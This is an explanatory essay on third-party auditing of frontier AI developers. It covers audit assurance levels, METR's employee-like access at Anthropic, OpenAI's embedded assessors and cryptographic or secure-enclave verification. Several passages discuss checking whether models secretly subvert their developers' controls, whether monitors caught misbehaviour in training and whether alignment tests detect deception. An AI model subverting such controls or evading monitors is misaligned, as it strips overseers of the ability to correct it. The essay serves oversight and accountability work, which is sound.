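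*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 for leading developers generally and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced ones. It describes AAL-3 as currently very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible, though both might become possible during 2027 with enough investment. Cost is a poor reason to refuse AAL-2, since a $1 million audit would take 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at California's $500 million threshold. Finding enough qualified auditors may be harder than paying for the audit.

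Even a thorough audit goes out of date when the company changes its model or safeguards. The paper recommends that each conclusion list the conditions it depends on and lapse when they no longer hold. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against the company, as financial auditors do.

### METR at Anthropic

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can examine models during training.

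METR had already reviewed confidential material without working inside Anthropic. To assess one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it read five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report along lines anticipated in the updated review. This kind of check lets an outsider test whether a company's argument is coherent, but the company supplies most of the evidence.

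On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members received company equipment and workspace. A Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, quotes the main terms. METR's access is roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto a METR report, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may tell readers whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

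With such access, METR can check claims about training, internal use of models and safety procedures. It can compare what a policy requires with what staff did, which testing the public model can't reveal. It can also compare a public statement with the private analysis behind it.

In a report on how fast Anthropic is improving its models, METR compared the public and private versions of an Anthropic document. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the comparison. In the public version, Anthropic said in August that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly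 two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public statement was specific and consistent with the 1.97 figure, but it left out how close the estimate was to the limit and how uncertain Anthropic was. Only someone who could read both versions would have noticed these omissions.

METR also made its own estimate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and examined data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The estimate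 therefore doesn't contradict Anthropic's August statement, which was only about AI's contribution.

Readers can't fully judge this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic explained that the material "could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

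For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the one it announced in October. The work began in August, so it may have followed older terms. The next METR report should show whether the narrow categories make a difference. Heavy redaction is avoidable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions except where noted.

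### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names four outside assessors. Apollo Research studies whether models secretly work against their developers, Transluce is a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire is a company that analyses the internal workings of models. The fourth is METR. Each has a different job:

| Assessor | What it will examine | A claim it could help check |
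|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Training, tests and internal use, over four months | No model has tried to subvert OpenAI's controls during internal use |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error | OpenAI's monitors caught the serious failures in that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests, over six weeks | The tests detect deception and manipulation |
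| Goodfire | The model's internals during training | Training has not produced a particular hidden problem |

Some of these claims are easier to disprove than to confirm. One logged attempt at subversion would disprove the claim in Apollo's row. If Apollo finds none, its conclusion will depend on how complete the logs are and how well it searched them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also includes a check on whether the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. Without that check, finding no suspicious records would be little evidence against subversion.

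OpenAI's terms for Transluce are tighter than Anthropic's. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce can publish which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

OpenAI can ask assessors to redact non-public information or delay publication. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

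*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes another rule from Apollo's announcement. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo could publish this if the logs confirmed it. If there were no logs and OpenAI declined to attest, Apollo could report only the refusal and how the refusal limited Apollo's conclusions. The rule guards against mistaken or half-remembered accounts, but for some internal procedures an employee's memory is the only evidence.

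Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of a September pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give embedded evaluators employee-level access. Transluce's description of its access supports this argument. The pilots had just begun by early December, so the quality of the published reports is still unknown.

### Checking claims or looking for evidence

Evaluators disagree about whether to start from companies' claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' safety claims. This gives each assessment a definite question and makes it harder for a company to reinterpret a bad result.

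Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, thinks this is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she calls companies' claims about losing control of AI "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove cleanly. She wants evaluators to investigate the major risks as scientists would, including those companies have made no claims about, and to publish as much evidence as possible. Other scientists could then disagree with an evaluator's judgement, and readers could tell a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one.

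Her objection is strongest for promises such as OpenAI's to "sufficiently minimize" risk, since an auditor can't verify a standard the company hasn't defined. It is weaker for Apollo's claim about internal use, which is about an event that either happened or didn't. An evaluator could reasonably check a company's claims and also make its own estimate, as METR did with Anthropic, whose public and private statements it compared.

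Evaluators' reports need the same scrutiny as company documents. Cotra notes that the team behind METR's report on the Hugging Face attack explained its methods but didn't share its prompts or code. Missing prompts are also a common reason outsiders can't repeat developers' tests. METR has no product to sell, so its omission is less suspicious, but outsiders still can't repeat its work exactly.

### Proofs and secure chips

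Cryptography could allow some checks without showing anyone the confidential material. Suppose a company wants to prove that its secret model got 90% on a secret test. In simplified form, a cryptographic proof would work like this:

1. The company publishes a sealed fingerprint of the model file, which commits it to that exact file without revealing the contents. The test's owner does the same for the questions and scoring program.
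2. The company runs the test, and software turns the record of the calculation into a mathematical proof.
3. Anyone can use a small program to check that the committed model, given the committed questions, produced the stated score. If the company changed the model or the score, the check fails.

The public sees neither the model nor the questions, but the company running the test normally sees the questions and could train a later model on them.

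Secure hardware can hide the test from the company too. Some chips have a sealed area, called a secure enclave, designed so that even the machine's owner can't read what is inside:

1. The company and the tester inspect and agree on the program that will run the test.
2. The chip loads the program into the enclave and signs a statement identifying it.
3. After checking the statement, the company sends in the encrypted model and the tester sends in the encrypted questions.
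4. The program runs the test and releases only the score, with a signed record of the fingerprints of both files.

Project Vail's *Building a Vocabulary for AI Assurance* describes how a company that runs a model over the internet could attach a proof to each answer, so that customers could confirm which model produced it. This would address a weakness of ordinary machine-readable records, which can't show whether customers are using the model the company tested.

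The main obstacle to cryptographic proofs is that they need far more computing than running the model itself. If each proof took 15 minutes, proving the 2,000 answers in the invented InvoiceReader test would take one machine about three weeks. Secure chips avoid most of this computing, but users have to trust the chip's maker and design. The AAL-4 proposal includes taking apart samples of the hardware to look for tampering.

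Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tested software from OpenMined, which builds privacy tools, in secure enclaves on Nvidia's H100 chips. As of January 2026, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, the tests had used only small systems that were not in commercial use.

Neither method can show whether the test was good, whether the model had seen similar questions in training, or whether the company tried ten models and published the proof for only the best one.

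### When a valid proof misleads

Paris, Moon and Guo (2026), in *Don't Trust the Process*, accept that AI companies may misrepresent their systems and that secrecy makes this easier. But they argue that technical verification can make matters worse, because existing methods involve fallacies that lead people to trust the methods too much and that dishonest companies can exploit.

In an invented example, a company called Rivermark sells software that recommends job applicants. It publishes a valid cryptographic proof that, in a test of 500 men and 500 women, the software recommended 40% of the men and 39% of the women. But Rivermark wrote the test applications itself, and none of them mentions a career break. The software scores applicants lower for career breaks, so at a real employer it recommends 40% of men and 28% of women.

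The proof is correct, but the ratio of 0.975 that it supports is irrelevant to that employer, where the ratio is 0.70. When a rejected applicant asks to see the test data, Rivermark replies that the data is a trade secret and that the proof makes seeing it unnecessary. Without the proof, the employer might have insisted on an inspection. Verification has helped Rivermark avoid explaining itself, much as Paris and colleagues fear.

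Still, the proof means Rivermark couldn't have invented the 39%. The damage comes from letting Rivermark choose the test and accepting the proof in place of access. An employer could avoid both mistakes by having an independent auditor choose realistic applications and by keeping the right to inspect the data. Paris and colleagues similarly want to combine technical and non-technical verification.

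The same danger exists with human auditors. A company could advertise an AAL-1 review as proof of safety, even though the reviewers had no way to detect concealment.

### Who pays and who chooses

Companies usually pay their own financial auditors, which gives auditors a reason to keep their clients happy. US law limits this danger for listed companies. A committee of independent directors hires the auditor, and a public oversight board, created after Enron and other accounting scandals, inspects audit firms. Listed companies are also required to have an audit.

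*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a similar board for AI, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. It also recommends standard contracts to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

METR is already less financially dependent on the companies it examines than financial auditors are. It relies mainly on donations and takes no money from leading AI companies or their employees, though it accepts large amounts of free access to the companies' models. Transluce is also taking no payment for its OpenAI pilot.

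Independence involves more than payment. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time.

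METR told the public that Anthropic had redacted most of the key evidence, and it criticised the wording of Anthropic's August statement. A reviewer under Anthropic's control would have been unlikely to do this, so flatly denying METR's independence goes too far. But Gyges is right about authority, because an evaluator that relies on a company's permission has a reason to avoid upsetting it, and readers can't see what the evaluator decided not to pursue.

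OpenAI's choice of Goodfire raises a different concern. According to a news report relayed by Mowshowitz, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but it gives the public weaker evidence than a report from an assessor with no such history.

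Donations are unlikely to pay for regular audits of every leading developer, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. One solution would be to fund the audits through a levy on developers and have an independent body assign the auditors. Companies would then not control who audits them or how much the auditors are paid, but the body would need enough expertise to recognise a weak audit.
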